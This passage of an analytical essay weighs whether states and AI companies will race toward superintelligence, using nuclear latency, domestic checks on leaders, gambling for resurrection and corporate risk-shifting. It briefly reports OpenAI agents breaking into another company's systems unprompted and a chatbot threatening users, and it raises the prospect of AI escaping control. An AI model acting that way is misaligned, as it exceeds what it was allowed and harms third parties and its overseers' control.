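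Latency also suggests a middle course between racing and staying out. Beijing may be hedging by building chip factories, power stations and a large workforce of engineers so that it could pursue superintelligence later. The cautious wording on general AI in its latest Five-Year Plan fits hedging better than racing. This is an inference from public behavior, and a secret program could look the same from outside. If Beijing began to pool the country's computing power for a single project, hedging would be a much less convincing explanation.

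The time between a decision and a dangerous capability could also be short. A developer could move chips from serving customers to training a more powerful model without building anything new. Like a country with enriched uranium, it would already have done much of the work. Nuclear engineers can calculate how long a plant needs to make enough uranium for one bomb, but nobody can make a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

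### Where the comparison breaks down

Japan, a latent nuclear state, gets electricity from its nuclear industry and perhaps some caution from its neighbors, but it has no bomb to use. AI developers, by contrast, usually sell each new capability soon after they create it, and customers start to depend on it. Exceptions include GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had trained but shelved in September. A withheld model is somewhat like a latent weapon, except that the company can use it internally straight away.

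A country that hedges in AI also has to keep advancing, perhaps faster than it would like, because it would soon fall behind if it stopped improving its models. Japan has stayed close to a bomb for decades without having to get closer, because the physics of the bomb doesn't change and an old design would still work. By the definition used here, a country that speeds up its AI development to keep its option open is racing, even if its government has never decided to seek superintelligence.

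A nuclear hedger also knows where the line is between permitted and forbidden work, and that it hasn't crossed it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to make nuclear weapons but allows them to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes under inspection. The rules against spreading nuclear weapons therefore permit latency, as Whitlark and Mehta (2019) point out. By the end of 2012, about half of the world's enrichment and reprocessing plants were under international safeguards. AI has no such treaty, and governments would have to agree on where to draw a line before they could discuss inspections.

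AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes a broader version of this objection. A country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even a crude one changes how other countries treat its owner, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. AI also has no ingredient as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have taken many to China, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.

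The objection about degrees weakens comparisons with the bomb more than comparisons with latency, because latency also comes in degrees. A country with a laboratory that can separate a few grams of plutonium is much less latent than one with a commercial plant. But every latent state, however advanced, has yet to take the same clear step of building a bomb. AI may have no equivalent step, unless superintelligence gives whoever builds it first a lasting advantage, a possibility AI Frontiers allows.

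Finally, AI can harm a rival by accident in a way that enrichment does not. A leak at a centrifuge plant may poison its workers, but it won't harm a company abroad. Civilian reactors are more dangerous, and the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 spread radioactive fallout across much of Europe. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026 although nobody had told them to, and a more capable system might do far more damage. A latent state can reassure its neighbors by convincing them that it won't build a bomb, but an AI developer's rivals would have reason to fear its mistakes even if they believed it meant no harm.

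## Whether checks on leaders restrain racing as they restrain war

Nikita Khrushchev lost power in October 1964 because his colleagues could plot against him in relative safety. The KGB, the Soviet secret police, answered to the party leadership, not just to him, and the plotters waited until they had the KGB's support. Stalin's colleagues could not have done this because he used the secret police to find and kill his rivals.

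A domestic audience can restrain a leader only if its members see what the leader is doing, expect it to hurt them, can act together, and have some way to punish the leader. War usually meets the first two conditions, since an invasion is hard to hide and people die in a defeat, but an AI race may meet neither.

### Checks pass on what the audience wants

Juntas and party machines can both punish their leaders, but Weeks expected juntas to be more belligerent because officers and civilians want different things. People who can punish a leader push him toward what they want, which may not be restraint.

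Domestic pressure has pushed governments both toward and away from nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks cite a study in which Matthew Kroenig found that democracies were more likely to seek the bomb, and he attributed this to domestic groups that favored it. They also cite scholars who credit mass protest with holding back weapons programs in Japan and parts of Europe.

A simple formula shows what this could mean for AI. Suppose a leader would choose pace L if left alone and his audience would choose pace A. He gives the audience's wishes a weight w, which is 0 if nobody can punish him and approaches 1 as punishment becomes certain:

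pace = (1 − w) × L + w × A

The table shows the result for a leader who would choose a pace of 70 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Weight on the audience's wishes | Audience wants 40 | Audience wants 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unchecked ruler) | 70 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 46 | 86 |

Stronger checks slow a leader down if the people behind them are more cautious than he is, and speed him up if they are less cautious. To predict whether a country will race, we therefore need to know what those people want as well as how strong the checks are.

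### What Americans want

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

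Americans also choose caution when pollsters mention its drawbacks. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of respondents, including 79 percent of Republicans, said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Nine percent preferred speed. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that registered voters chose regulation even if America might lose its lead.

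The polls on the most advanced AI come mostly from groups that want to regulate it, so their wording deserves some suspicion. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64 percent wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could show it was safe. In AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 63 percent preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, although mandatory safety standards were more popular than either. Polls by news organizations and Gallup also found caution, so it is unlikely that the campaigners' wording created it.

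However, Americans also want to stay ahead of China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll in which most people wanted AI slowed but not stopped, and most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports similar support for keeping the lead. Support looks weaker in a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), in which 43 percent called American leadership in AI extremely or very important and 22 percent called it not too important or not important at all.

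These wishes are compatible if people want both countries to slow down while America stays ahead. But a president alone can't make China slow down. If he has to choose, he can cite the polls about China to justify racing or the polls about safety to justify regulating. Polls that force voters to choose suggest they would usually prefer caution. In a December 2025 poll, reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten voters favored careful development and two in ten favored moving quickly to stay ahead of countries like China.

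Public opinion could still shift. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, found that Americans' views of AI had become less favorable after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. Voters might become more impatient after a Chinese breakthrough or more cautious after a serious accident.

### Why voters have trouble enforcing caution

Voters can't see most of what they would need to judge. They see new products, but not whether a company shortened safety tests to release them. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models three weeks before it told the public. Voters also misjudge who is ahead. When asked which country was more advanced in AI, Americans in the Pew Research Center survey were three times as likely to name China as the United States, although many weren't sure. The strongest models at the time were American, so a president could lose votes for falling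 behind even while the country was ahead.

The harm from racing is also uncertain and may come late. A leader who starts a losing war often has to face the public while the war is still going on. Suppose a president thinks faster AI development carries a 10 percent chance of disaster, and that any disaster has a one in four chance of happening before he leaves office. The chance of a disaster during his time in office is then only 2.5 percent, while any economic growth from faster development might help him at the next election. A severe enough disaster might also leave no voters alive to punish the leaders responsible.

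Opponents of a government can coordinate more safely in a democracy than in a dictatorship, because no one goes to prison for voting against the government. But voters who want caution have to know which candidate will deliver it. In the poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, few Americans thought either party was better on AI. Early in 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center similarly found that concern about AI crossed party lines and that the public was waiting to see what politicians would do. If cautious voters split evenly between the parties, neither party has much to fear from them.

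Voters find it easier to act against a data center, because it has a fixed location and usually needs a local permit. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 percent of Americans opposed new data centers in their area and 21 percent supported them. This opposition helps explain the ballot measures that voters passed in November. Blocking a data center may slow a developer, but it doesn't make developers test their models more carefully.

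Even angry voters may disagree about whom to blame. When Fox News asked who should oversee AI, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. In the Associated Press poll, 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but the Constitution bars him from running for president again, so voters can punish only his party. Voters also don't choose who runs OpenAI or Google.

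Investors and technology companies have fewer of these problems. They are relatively few, have a lot of money at stake, and can reward a politician with donations or punish a chief executive by selling shares. A president may therefore hear more from a small group that profits from speed than from a large public that would prefer caution. In the formula, A would then be the wishes of the people who can reward or punish leaders, which may be far from the national average.

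### Elite opinion in Washington and Beijing

Influential Americans disagree about racing. Change Research names Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks among those who argue that regulation could make America lose its lead. Leaders of some frontier developers have asked for a slowdown, even though their companies would bear much of the cost.

Ordinary Republicans are somewhat more favorable to racing than Democrats. The Pew Research Center found that 54 percent of Republicans considered American leadership in AI important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. But the Los Angeles Times reported that about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, as did about three-quarters of Democrats. A Republican president who raced would therefore be ignoring many of his own voters as well as many Democrats.

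Chinese opinion is harder to judge. In a 2024 online survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products brought more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Online surveys tend to leave out poorer and rural Chinese, and people can like AI products without wanting superintelligence. Still, if Chinese citizens had more power over their government, they might well ask for faster development.

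Ordinary citizens cannot remove Xi Jinping, so the opinions of senior party officials matter more, but there appears to be no reliable public survey of those opinions. Official statements express both ambition and caution. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems to warn of dangers and respond to emergencies. Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, has joined Western researchers in warning about loss of control over AI. So a prominent person in China can express these worries openly, but that isn't evidence that anyone would punish Xi for ignoring them.

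### Whether AI protects a ruler as the bomb does

If nobody can punish a ruler, his own aims matter more, including his wish to keep foreigners from overthrowing him. Way and Weeks think Kim Jong Il must have wanted the bomb more after seeing what happened to Saddam Hussein. Foreign governments hesitate to undermine a nuclear-armed dictator, even secretly, because terrorists or rebel soldiers could get his weapons if his regime collapsed.

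AI offers much weaker protection against invasion than nuclear weapons do. A few crude nuclear weapons can deter a superpower, but a second-rate AI model probably can't. The ruler of a small country would have to overtake the leading developers to get similar protection from AI, and he has little chance of doing so. China and Russia could make a more serious attempt, but their rulers have less need of another deterrent because they already have nuclear weapons. They might still race if they feared that a rival's AI could disable those weapons.

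AI is more useful against threats from inside the country. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined Chinese records of unrest, police purchases and new software, and found that police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after local protests, along with more high-resolution cameras.

Beraja and colleagues tested whether the technology worked by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but which police can't control. Weather that usually encouraged protests had less effect in places where police had already acquired more of this AI. AI that other government agencies had bought made no such difference, which suggests the policing tools themselves were responsible.

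The police purchases also helped their suppliers. Two years after its first contract with police in an area with unusually high recent unrest, a company had produced about 49 percent more software than it otherwise would have. The gain included commercial products, and these companies became about three times as likely to start exporting. A ruler who buys AI for the police out of fear of protest can therefore also be funding AI development well beyond policing.

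The study by Beraja and colleagues is good evidence that AI can help an autocrat stay in power, but weaker evidence that he would race to build superintelligence. Facial recognition is far from today's most advanced AI, and the study describes the new software mostly as small inventions. A ruler who wants to watch his citizens can buy existing products. He would have a stronger reason to hurry if more capable AI became much better at predicting protests or replacing disloyal officials.

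AI might make a ruler less dependent on the people who enforce his rule. Police departments that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer officers and shifted their hiring toward skilled desk jobs.

But a ruler who fears disloyalty might also be wary of advanced AI. The engineers who maintain the software for his police or weapons might be able to turn it against him. An AI that acted on its own aims could be worse, because he couldn't control it as he controls people, by arresting them or threatening their families. Personalist rulers spend much of their time keeping anyone else in the country from having independent power, so they have more reason than most leaders to fear a machine that might acquire it.

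This fear may lead such rulers to use AI heavily while keeping it narrow and closely supervised. The fear would restrain them from racing only if they believed AI could escape control. A ruler who sees AI as an obedient tool will regard more capable AI as an advantage. There is little direct evidence on which view is more common among dictators.

### Whether former rebels would race

Some rulers would take greater risks than others even if they faced the same domestic checks. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013), in *When Leaders Matter*, studied 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000. They estimated that, among otherwise typical leaders, a former rebel was 6.4 times as likely to pursue nuclear weapons in a given year as someone who had never rebelled (nearly 25 percent versus about 4 percent).

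The ratio is more informative than the percentages because the calculation assumes that no leader had spent any time in office without a weapons program. This assumption makes pursuit look more common than it was. In the raw data for the 1980s, the figures were 8.4 percent for former rebels and 2.2 percent for other leaders.

Many rebels become dictators, so personalist rule could in principle explain why former rebels are more likely than other leaders to pursue nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Horowitz checked this by including both characteristics in one model. The odds of pursuing the bomb were about seven times as high for leaders with rebel experience and a little under three times as high under personalist rule, although the second result was significant only at the 10 percent level. Some of the apparent effect of unchecked rule may therefore come from the sort of people who become unchecked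 rulers.

Their definition of a rebel is broad. Of the 41 leaders in their data who pursued the bomb, 14 governed France or Yugoslavia, and all 14 count as former rebels. Many politicians in both countries had resisted occupation during the Second World War, so a shared national experience could explain part of the pattern. Still, the result held when the researchers excluded the French leaders, and also when they counted only leaders who started a program rather than inheriting one.

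Fuhrmann and Horowitz think former rebels value independence, distrust foreign promises and accept more risk. A distrustful leader might want AI and chips made in his own country, but he could build them slowly. Willingness to take risks is more relevant to racing, because a leader who accepts more risk may do less safety testing to save time.

However, rebel experience is a poor way to identify risk-takers among the people now directing AI development. Xi Jinping was born four years after the Communists won China's civil war and rose through the party's ranks. Most executives at frontier developers built their careers in companies or universities. Finding the risk-takers among them requires a different measure, such as overconfidence, which economists have studied in chief executives.

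Vanity might matter too. Way and Weeks argue that some personalist rulers want nuclear weapons as proof of their own greatness. They describe how Muammar Gaddafi gathered more than 200 African kings and tribal rulers in 2008 to promote a single government for the continent. Such a ruler would probably enjoy announcing that his country had the world's best AI, but he might get enough prestige from publicly launching a less advanced national chatbot.

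### Wanting to race and being able to

Many unchecked rulers have wanted nuclear weapons but could not build them. In *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, Braut-Hegghammer notes that personalist dictators appear more likely to seek the bomb but less likely to get it. She used documents and interviews to reconstruct the programs in Iraq and Libya. Saddam Hussein split the Iraqi state into competing parts, while Gaddafi dismantled Libya's institutions to create what he called a stateless state. Libya failed badly, but Iraq was close to a major breakthrough when the Gulf War ceasefire interrupted its program in 1991.

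Both rulers had weakened the state to protect themselves, then needed a capable state to run a difficult project. Braut-Hegghammer argues that weak institutions made it burdensome for the rulers to manage the details themselves and hard to oversee anyone else who did.

The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues more broadly that bomb programs are likely to progress most slowly where a ruler governs through personal favors rather than a professional bureaucracy. Such rulers tend to interfere with their scientists and reward loyalty over good work. Way and Weeks discuss his argument and point out that personalist rulers don't always govern this way. Stalin dominated the Soviet Union but kept a highly developed bureaucracy, and the country tested its first bomb in 1949, only four years after the United States.

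Unchecked rule may also weaken the economy that an AI program depends on. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compared economic performance in up to 177 countries between 1960 and 2010. On one set of measures, average annual growth was 2.4 percent in democracies, 2.3 percent in institutionalized autocracies and 1.4 percent in personalist ones. The study found no consistent difference between democracies and institutionalized autocracies after accounting for each country's earlier income and lasting characteristics.

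Evidence that personalist rule lowers national income depends on how researchers measure personalism. The effect was statistically significant in three of the seven main tests, where a change from democracy to personalist rule reduced national income by about 1 percent in the first year. The measures of personalism agree poorly with one another, and some conflict even on Mao. The study also ends before Xi took power, although Blattman and colleagues name him as a leader who has since removed checks on his rule.

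Their most relevant result for AI is that private investment was lower under personalist rulers by one of their main measures, while public investment was not. A dictator could pay for a reactor from the state budget. Frontier AI needs huge data centers, scarce chips and engineers who can find work abroad, and private investors have supplied most of the money. People may hesitate to build an expensive company that the ruler can take from them.

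China has kept a large professional bureaucracy and successful private companies, so its AI program is unlikely to fail as Libya's bomb program did. If personalist rule hurts the program, it will more likely do so by wasting money, driving away researchers or making investors cautious. For most other personalist rulers, these obstacles probably prevent them from building frontier AI, however much they want it.

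Dictators whose institutions are too weak to build advanced AI could still acquire AI that somebody else built. A dictator can download an openly released model and use it without understanding how it works, which he can't do with a nuclear weapon. Weak institutions would then be less of an obstacle to having dangerous AI than to using it safely. A ruler trying to catch up might also cut safety work because that is easier than fixing a shortage of engineers.

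### How poor advice could affect safety

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described a "dictator's dilemma", in which people are so afraid of a ruler that they stop telling him what he needs to know. Blattman and colleagues suggest that this problem could be worse where one man or a small group makes every decision, but only as one possible reason for bad economic decisions, and they do not test it directly.

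Before a war, frightened advisers may tell a ruler that his army is stronger than it is. In an AI program, they might hide a failed safety test or claim that a flaw was fixed. The ruler would then approve a dangerous system without knowingly taking the risk. An unaccountable ruler could therefore cause a disaster even if he is cautious.

Poor advice can make a leader more or less likely to race. Officials who want more money may exaggerate a rival's progress, which would encourage the leader to race. Officials who want to please him may exaggerate their own progress, and he might then see no need to hurry. The argument about poor advice therefore applies more clearly to accidents than to racing.

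Other organizations also suppress bad news. The Soviet Union was an institutionalized regime by 1975, but after a reactor accident near Leningrad that year, its authorities didn't tell operators at other plants enough about the design flaw behind the accident. A reactor of the same type exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. A few months before Chernobyl, engineers at the American company Morton Thiokol advised NASA not to launch the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather. Their managers overruled them after NASA objected, and all seven astronauts died in the launch.

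AI companies have some of the same problems. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman apologized after journalists revealed the terms, and the company released former employees from them. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies to let staff raise safety concerns without retaliation.

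An engineer who brings bad news to a chief executive still risks much less than an official who brings it to a dictator. She might lose her job and some shares, but a competitor would probably hire her, and she can speak to journalists or regulators. A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large frontier developers to let them report anonymously. These protections don't help if she never notices the problem, or if she keeps quiet because she hopes to get rich when the model is released.

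Outside reviewers are harder for a company to intimidate than its own staff. The reviewers from METR and Redwood Research who examined OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 did not depend on OpenAI for promotions. A personalist ruler could also invite outside experts, but any who lived in his country would have much the same reason as his staff to tell him everything was fine.

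## Leaders who take risks because they are losing

Voters and party elders have little power to restrain a leader who already expects them to remove him. They can't punish him much more for making matters worse, so a reckless plan that might save him becomes attractive. Economists and political scientists use the term "gambling for resurrection" for choosing a risky course, despite its poor average results, because only an unlikely success would save the leader's position.

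Leaders who are losing are tempted to take risks partly because the public knows less than they do. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) treats a head of government as an agent whom the public employs but can't easily supervise. He knows more than voters do about how a foreign intervention is likely to go, and they don't know whether he is adventurous or timid, so they judge him largely by results. Removing every leader whose war goes badly would discourage some foolish wars but give a leader who is already losing a reason to fight on, while forgiving failure would discourage fewer wars.

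### A simple gamble

Suppose a president is losing a war and can either settle or launch a last offensive. The numbers are invented.

| Choice and result | Probability | Value to the country | President keeps office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle | Certain | −1 | No |
| Attack and succeed | 20% | +3 | Yes |
| Attack and fail | 80% | −4 | No |

If the leader attacks, the country's expected value falls from −1 to −2.6 (0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 4), while his own chance of staying in office rises from zero to 20 percent. A failed offensive leaves the country three points worse off than a settlement. He is no worse off, because a settlement would also have removed him from office.

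A more patriotic president, who added the country's result to his own, would attack only if staying in office was worth more to him than eight points on the country's scale. He would also have less reason to attack if he might keep his post after settling. If the chance of that were 20 percent, the offensive would gain him nothing. Voters can therefore remove much of the temptation by forgiving a leader who settles.

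People may also gamble to avoid a loss when their jobs are safe. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979 that 92 percent of participants in an experiment preferred an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 imaginary Israeli pounds to a certain loss of 3,000, even though the gamble had a larger average loss. A leader could take a similar risk to avoid a national humiliation, even if nobody threatened his position. In historical cases, this motive can rarely be separated from fear of losing office, because leaders who lose wars usually have both.

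### What defeat does to leaders

In *War and Punishment* (2000), the political scientist Hein Goemans argued that leaders are most tempted to gamble on continuing a losing war in regimes that are neither fully democratic nor fully repressive. A democratic leader who loses a war can usually retire in safety, and a dictator with a strong police force can survive a limited defeat by suppressing his critics. The leader of a mixed regime is too weak to suppress his critics and has too many enemies to retire safely. He may face exile, prison or death even after a modest defeat, so he has little more to lose by fighting on and risking a disastrous one.

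Goemans's main example is Germany in the First World War, whose rulers feared that a peace without gains would bring revolution. In January 1917 they approved unrestricted submarine warfare, although they knew it would probably bring the United States into the war. The naval staff had calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within about five months. Britain held out, the United States joined the war in April, and the Kaiser fled to the Netherlands in November 1918.

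War can also help a leader while harming his country. *International Conflict and the Tenure of Leaders* (Chiozza and Goemans, 2004) found that political institutions strongly affect what a leader gains or loses from conflict, and that war doesn't necessarily leave him worse off.

*Leaders and International Conflict*, a 2011 book by the same two researchers, distinguishes leaders who might lose an election or a party vote from those who might fall to a coup or revolt. Using records from 1919 to 2003, they found that leaders at risk of violent removal were more likely to start conflicts. Fighting can make such a leader safer even without a spectacular victory. It keeps restless officers busy away from the capital, and it can destroy the bases of exiles who are planning to return. Some wars that look like desperate gambles may therefore reduce the ruler's own risk.

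A leader's willingness to compromise should depend both on his fate after losing office and on how much the outcome of the dispute affects his chance of keeping it, according to Debs and Goemans (2010) in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*. As an invented example, suppose a concession raises a prime minister's chance of losing office by 10 percentage points, and retirement would lower her well-being by 1 unit. Her expected loss is 0.1 units. If the same concession raises a general's chance by 40 points, and he expects a prison term that would lower his well-being by 5 units, his expected loss is 2 units, or 20 times as much. Debs and Goemans report that their theory successfully predicts which non-democratic regimes become involved in wars.

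In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Jessica Weeks argues that personalist rulers usually survive defeat because the people around them can't organize to remove them, while leaders who answer to regime insiders often lose power. Saddam Hussein ruled for 12 years after his army's defeat in Kuwait. General Leopoldo Galtieri, who led Argentina's junta, lost the presidency within days of Argentina's surrender in the Falkland Islands in June 1982. Sarah Croco and Weeks found in 2016 that the result of a war affected a leader's survival mainly if the leader was both easy to remove and responsible for the war.

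If Weeks is right, most personalist rulers don't need to gamble for resurrection, because they can lose and stay in power. The leaders most tempted to gamble would be those whom colleagues or voters can remove, which reverses the pattern for starting disputes. Goemans and his co-authors instead point to any ruler who expects a violent end, including many personalist ones. Both views could be correct if most personalist rulers stay in power after defeat but the few who fall suffer terribly. There have been too few clear defeats since 1945 to estimate precisely, for each kind of regime, how often defeated rulers fall and how badly those who fall suffer.

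### Adding a catastrophe to the gamble

A leader who gambles on dangerous AI could cause an accident that kills him as well as his enemies. Suppose he is losing an AI race and expects to lose office because of it. He could order a crash program with very little safety work, which has a 20 percent chance of success, a 70 percent chance of ordinary failure and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Office is worth 1 to him, losing it is worth 0, and catastrophe is worth −K. Accepting defeat then gives him 0, and the crash program gives him:

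0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 − 0.1 × K = 0.2 − 0.1K

The program is worth more than accepting defeat only if K is below 2, meaning that the drop from retirement to catastrophe is less than twice as bad for him as the drop from office to retirement. Most politicians would presumably consider their own death, and perhaps their families' deaths, much worse than that. Nobody has measured these quantities, so this is only an illustration, but the shared danger can remove an incentive that would be strong in war.

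The limit on K moves a long way if the leader expects something different from accepting defeat.

| What he expects if he accepts defeat | The crash program pays if |
|---|---|
| He loses office and retires safely | K is below 2 |
| He has a 10% chance of keeping office | K is below 1 |
| He has a 20% chance of keeping office | Never |
| He loses office and goes to prison, which is worth −1 to him | K is below 5 |

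In the last row, we assume he also goes to prison if the program fails without causing a catastrophe. A ruler in that position has less to lose from a catastrophe, so he will tolerate a worse one.

The leader's beliefs about the danger matter just as much. If K were 10 and he expected to retire safely, he would order the program only if he thought the chance of catastrophe was below 2 percent. Frightened advisers could easily leave him believing it was that low.

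### Whether losing an AI race would cost a leader his office

Defeat is harder to identify in an AI race than in a war, where the losing army surrenders or retreats, often on a day that people remember for decades. Nobody surrenders in an AI race, and even experts may disagree about when one side lost. No head of government is known to have lost office for falling behind in one.

The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 came closest to a public defeat for the United States, because it made investors doubt the American lead. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on January 27. Trump, who had been president for a week, described the release as a wake-up call for American industry. There is little sign that voters blamed him, and he could easily have blamed his predecessor.

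American politics after Sputnik is a better test. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957, and Democrats accused President Dwight Eisenhower of complacency. His Gallup approval rating fell from above 70 percent in early 1957 to about 50 percent in spring 1958. In the 1958 elections, Republicans lost nearly 50 seats in the House and 13 in the Senate. But a recession had begun in August 1957, and in September Eisenhower had angered many white southerners by sending troops to desegregate a school in Little Rock, Arkansas. Sputnik probably hurt him, but it's hard to say how much.

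In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a supposed "missile gap" with the Soviet Union and narrowly defeated Richard Nixon, Eisenhower's vice president. The United States was in fact ahead in long-range missiles, as it is in AI today, but voters had no easy way to know that.

Eisenhower responded to Sputnik mostly with money and new institutions. He created NASA and signed a law to fund science education, but he resisted calls for a much larger military buildup. The launch attempt of December 1957 was closer to a gamble. Under pressure to match the Soviets, the government tried to orbit a small satellite on a Vanguard rocket that engineers had planned as a test vehicle. The rocket rose about four feet and exploded in front of the press.

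British leaders had faced similar pressure in 1909, when newspapers and the opposition demanded eight new battleships to stay ahead of Germany. Ministers had been arguing over whether to build four or six, and ended up building eight. In both countries, fear of falling behind made governments spend more and move faster. Both governments were racing, but neither took a desperate risk to save itself.

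A gamble also has to succeed before the leader loses power. A general may be able to launch an offensive within weeks, whereas a large data center usually takes more than a year to build. A president who is behind in the polls six months before an election can't overtake a rival country in AI before the vote. He could still press companies to release models they have already trained, so a desperate politician is more likely to shorten safety tests than to start a new national project.

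### Companies that are close to failure

The incentive to gamble applies more to a failing company than to most heads of government. Michael Jensen and William Meckling explained the company's incentive in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). Shareholders have limited liability, so they can't lose more than they invested. Once a company owes more than it is worth, its lenders bear most of any further loss, while its shareholders would collect much of the gain from a recovery. Shareholders may then favor riskier projects at the lenders' expense, which economists call risk-shifting.

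Imagine an AI developer that has $80 million and owes $100 million. If it closes, the lenders take the $80 million and the shareholders get nothing. If it rushes out an unsafe model, it has a 20 percent chance of ending up with $200 million and an 80 percent chance of ending up with $10 million.

| Expected value | Close the company | Release the unsafe model |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | $0 | $20 million |
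| Lenders | $80 million | $28 million |
| Total | $80 million | $48 million |

The release destroys $32 million of expected value, before counting any harm to the public, and the shareholders still prefer it.

Many American savings and loan associations made riskier loans in the 1980s because they were insolvent. They stayed open, and the government insured their deposits, so savers had little reason to withdraw their money. The cleanup cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

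Evidence from other industries is mixed. In a 2008 study, the economist Assaf Eisdorfer found signs of risk-shifting among American companies in financial distress. But in a 2016 study, Erik Gilje found that oil and gas companies invested less in risky exploration as they came closer to distress, perhaps because banks watched them and put conditions on their loans.

The largest technology companies are far from insolvent, so risk-shifting probably explains little of their behavior. It is more likely to explain the behavior of a startup that trails its rivals and is running out of cash, even if the startup has no debt. Venture capitalists make their money from a few great successes and expect most of their companies to fail, so a careful release that attracts no attention does little for them. If developers borrow more of what they spend, as Ferguson expects, they will have stronger incentives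 to shift risk onto others.

Rich companies can also hurry because they are behind. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, which had about 3 percent of the market and so had few customers to lose. The chatbot soon insulted and threatened some users. Google had far more search customers to lose, but it released its own chatbot, Bard, the following month. Bloomberg later reported that a Google manager had overruled her team's judgment that Bard was not ready. She said she had passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch. Neither company's survival was at stake, so this was ordinary racing rather than gambling for resurrection.

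### States that fear permanent defeat

A whole country can be in the position of a leader who is about to lose office. In the summer of 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil, most of which came from America. Japan's navy had reserves for perhaps two years. Its leaders doubted they could win a long war, but they thought Japan would soon be too weak to fight at all. Hideki Tojo, the army minister, told the prime minister that a man must sometimes jump with his eyes closed from the platform of Kiyomizu Temple, high above a hillside in Kyoto. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

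A government might reason the same way if it believed that a rival's superintelligence would dominate it forever. American restrictions on advanced chips resemble the oil embargo in that they could persuade Chinese leaders that waiting will only make China weaker. But China still makes its own chips, and its developers can learn from foreign models. Leaders in an AI race can also keep putting off the gamble because nobody knows when a lead in AI would become permanent, or whether it ever would, whereas Japan's navy could calculate when its oil would run out.

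Domestic checks would do little to prevent a gamble of this kind. Losing would subordinate voters and party elders as well as their leader, so they might support a desperate program as readily as the leader did.

Rulers who are losing a war have the strongest motive to gamble with AI, because they can see defeat coming and some expect to die in it. Nazi Germany's last months show how far such a government will lower its standards. In September 1944 its air ministry asked for designs for a cheap jet fighter, and the winner, the Heinkel He 162, first flew on December 6. Four days later the prototype's wooden wing broke apart because of faulty glue and the crash killed the pilot, but production went ahead.

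A losing ruler probably wouldn't have time to train a frontier model, but he could quickly let an existing system choose targets without human approval, or tell it to attack an enemy's power grid and let it work out how. Commanders would normally test such a system for months, but a ruler who expected to be dead or in prison before the tests finished might not wait for the results.

### How trailing competitors behave in models of a race

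Formal models of AI racing usually treat each country as a single actor, so they leave out a leader's fear of losing office. Even in these models, the trailing country may take more risks. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) call one such case Subversion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint about two states that could each build superintelligence. The leading state pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway. The trailing state races because it sees a small chance of overtaking a careful rival.

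Another example with invented numbers shows how a catastrophe that would hurt both states equally can deter only one of them. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both sides. The leading state has a 90 percent chance of winning if both states race or both pause, and an 80 percent chance if only the laggard races. A winner that raced has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a winner that paused to make its system safe has none.

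| | Value of pausing | Value of racing | Races if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard, if the leader pauses | 0.1 | 0.18 − 0.02C | C is below 4 |
| Leader, if the laggard races | 0.8 − 0.02C | 0.81 − 0.1C | C is below 0.125 |

For any C between 0.125 and 4, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The laggard would probably lose even if it raced, so by racing it raises the chance of catastrophe only from zero to 2 percent. If the leader raced too, the chance would rise to 10 percent, and the leader would gain very little.

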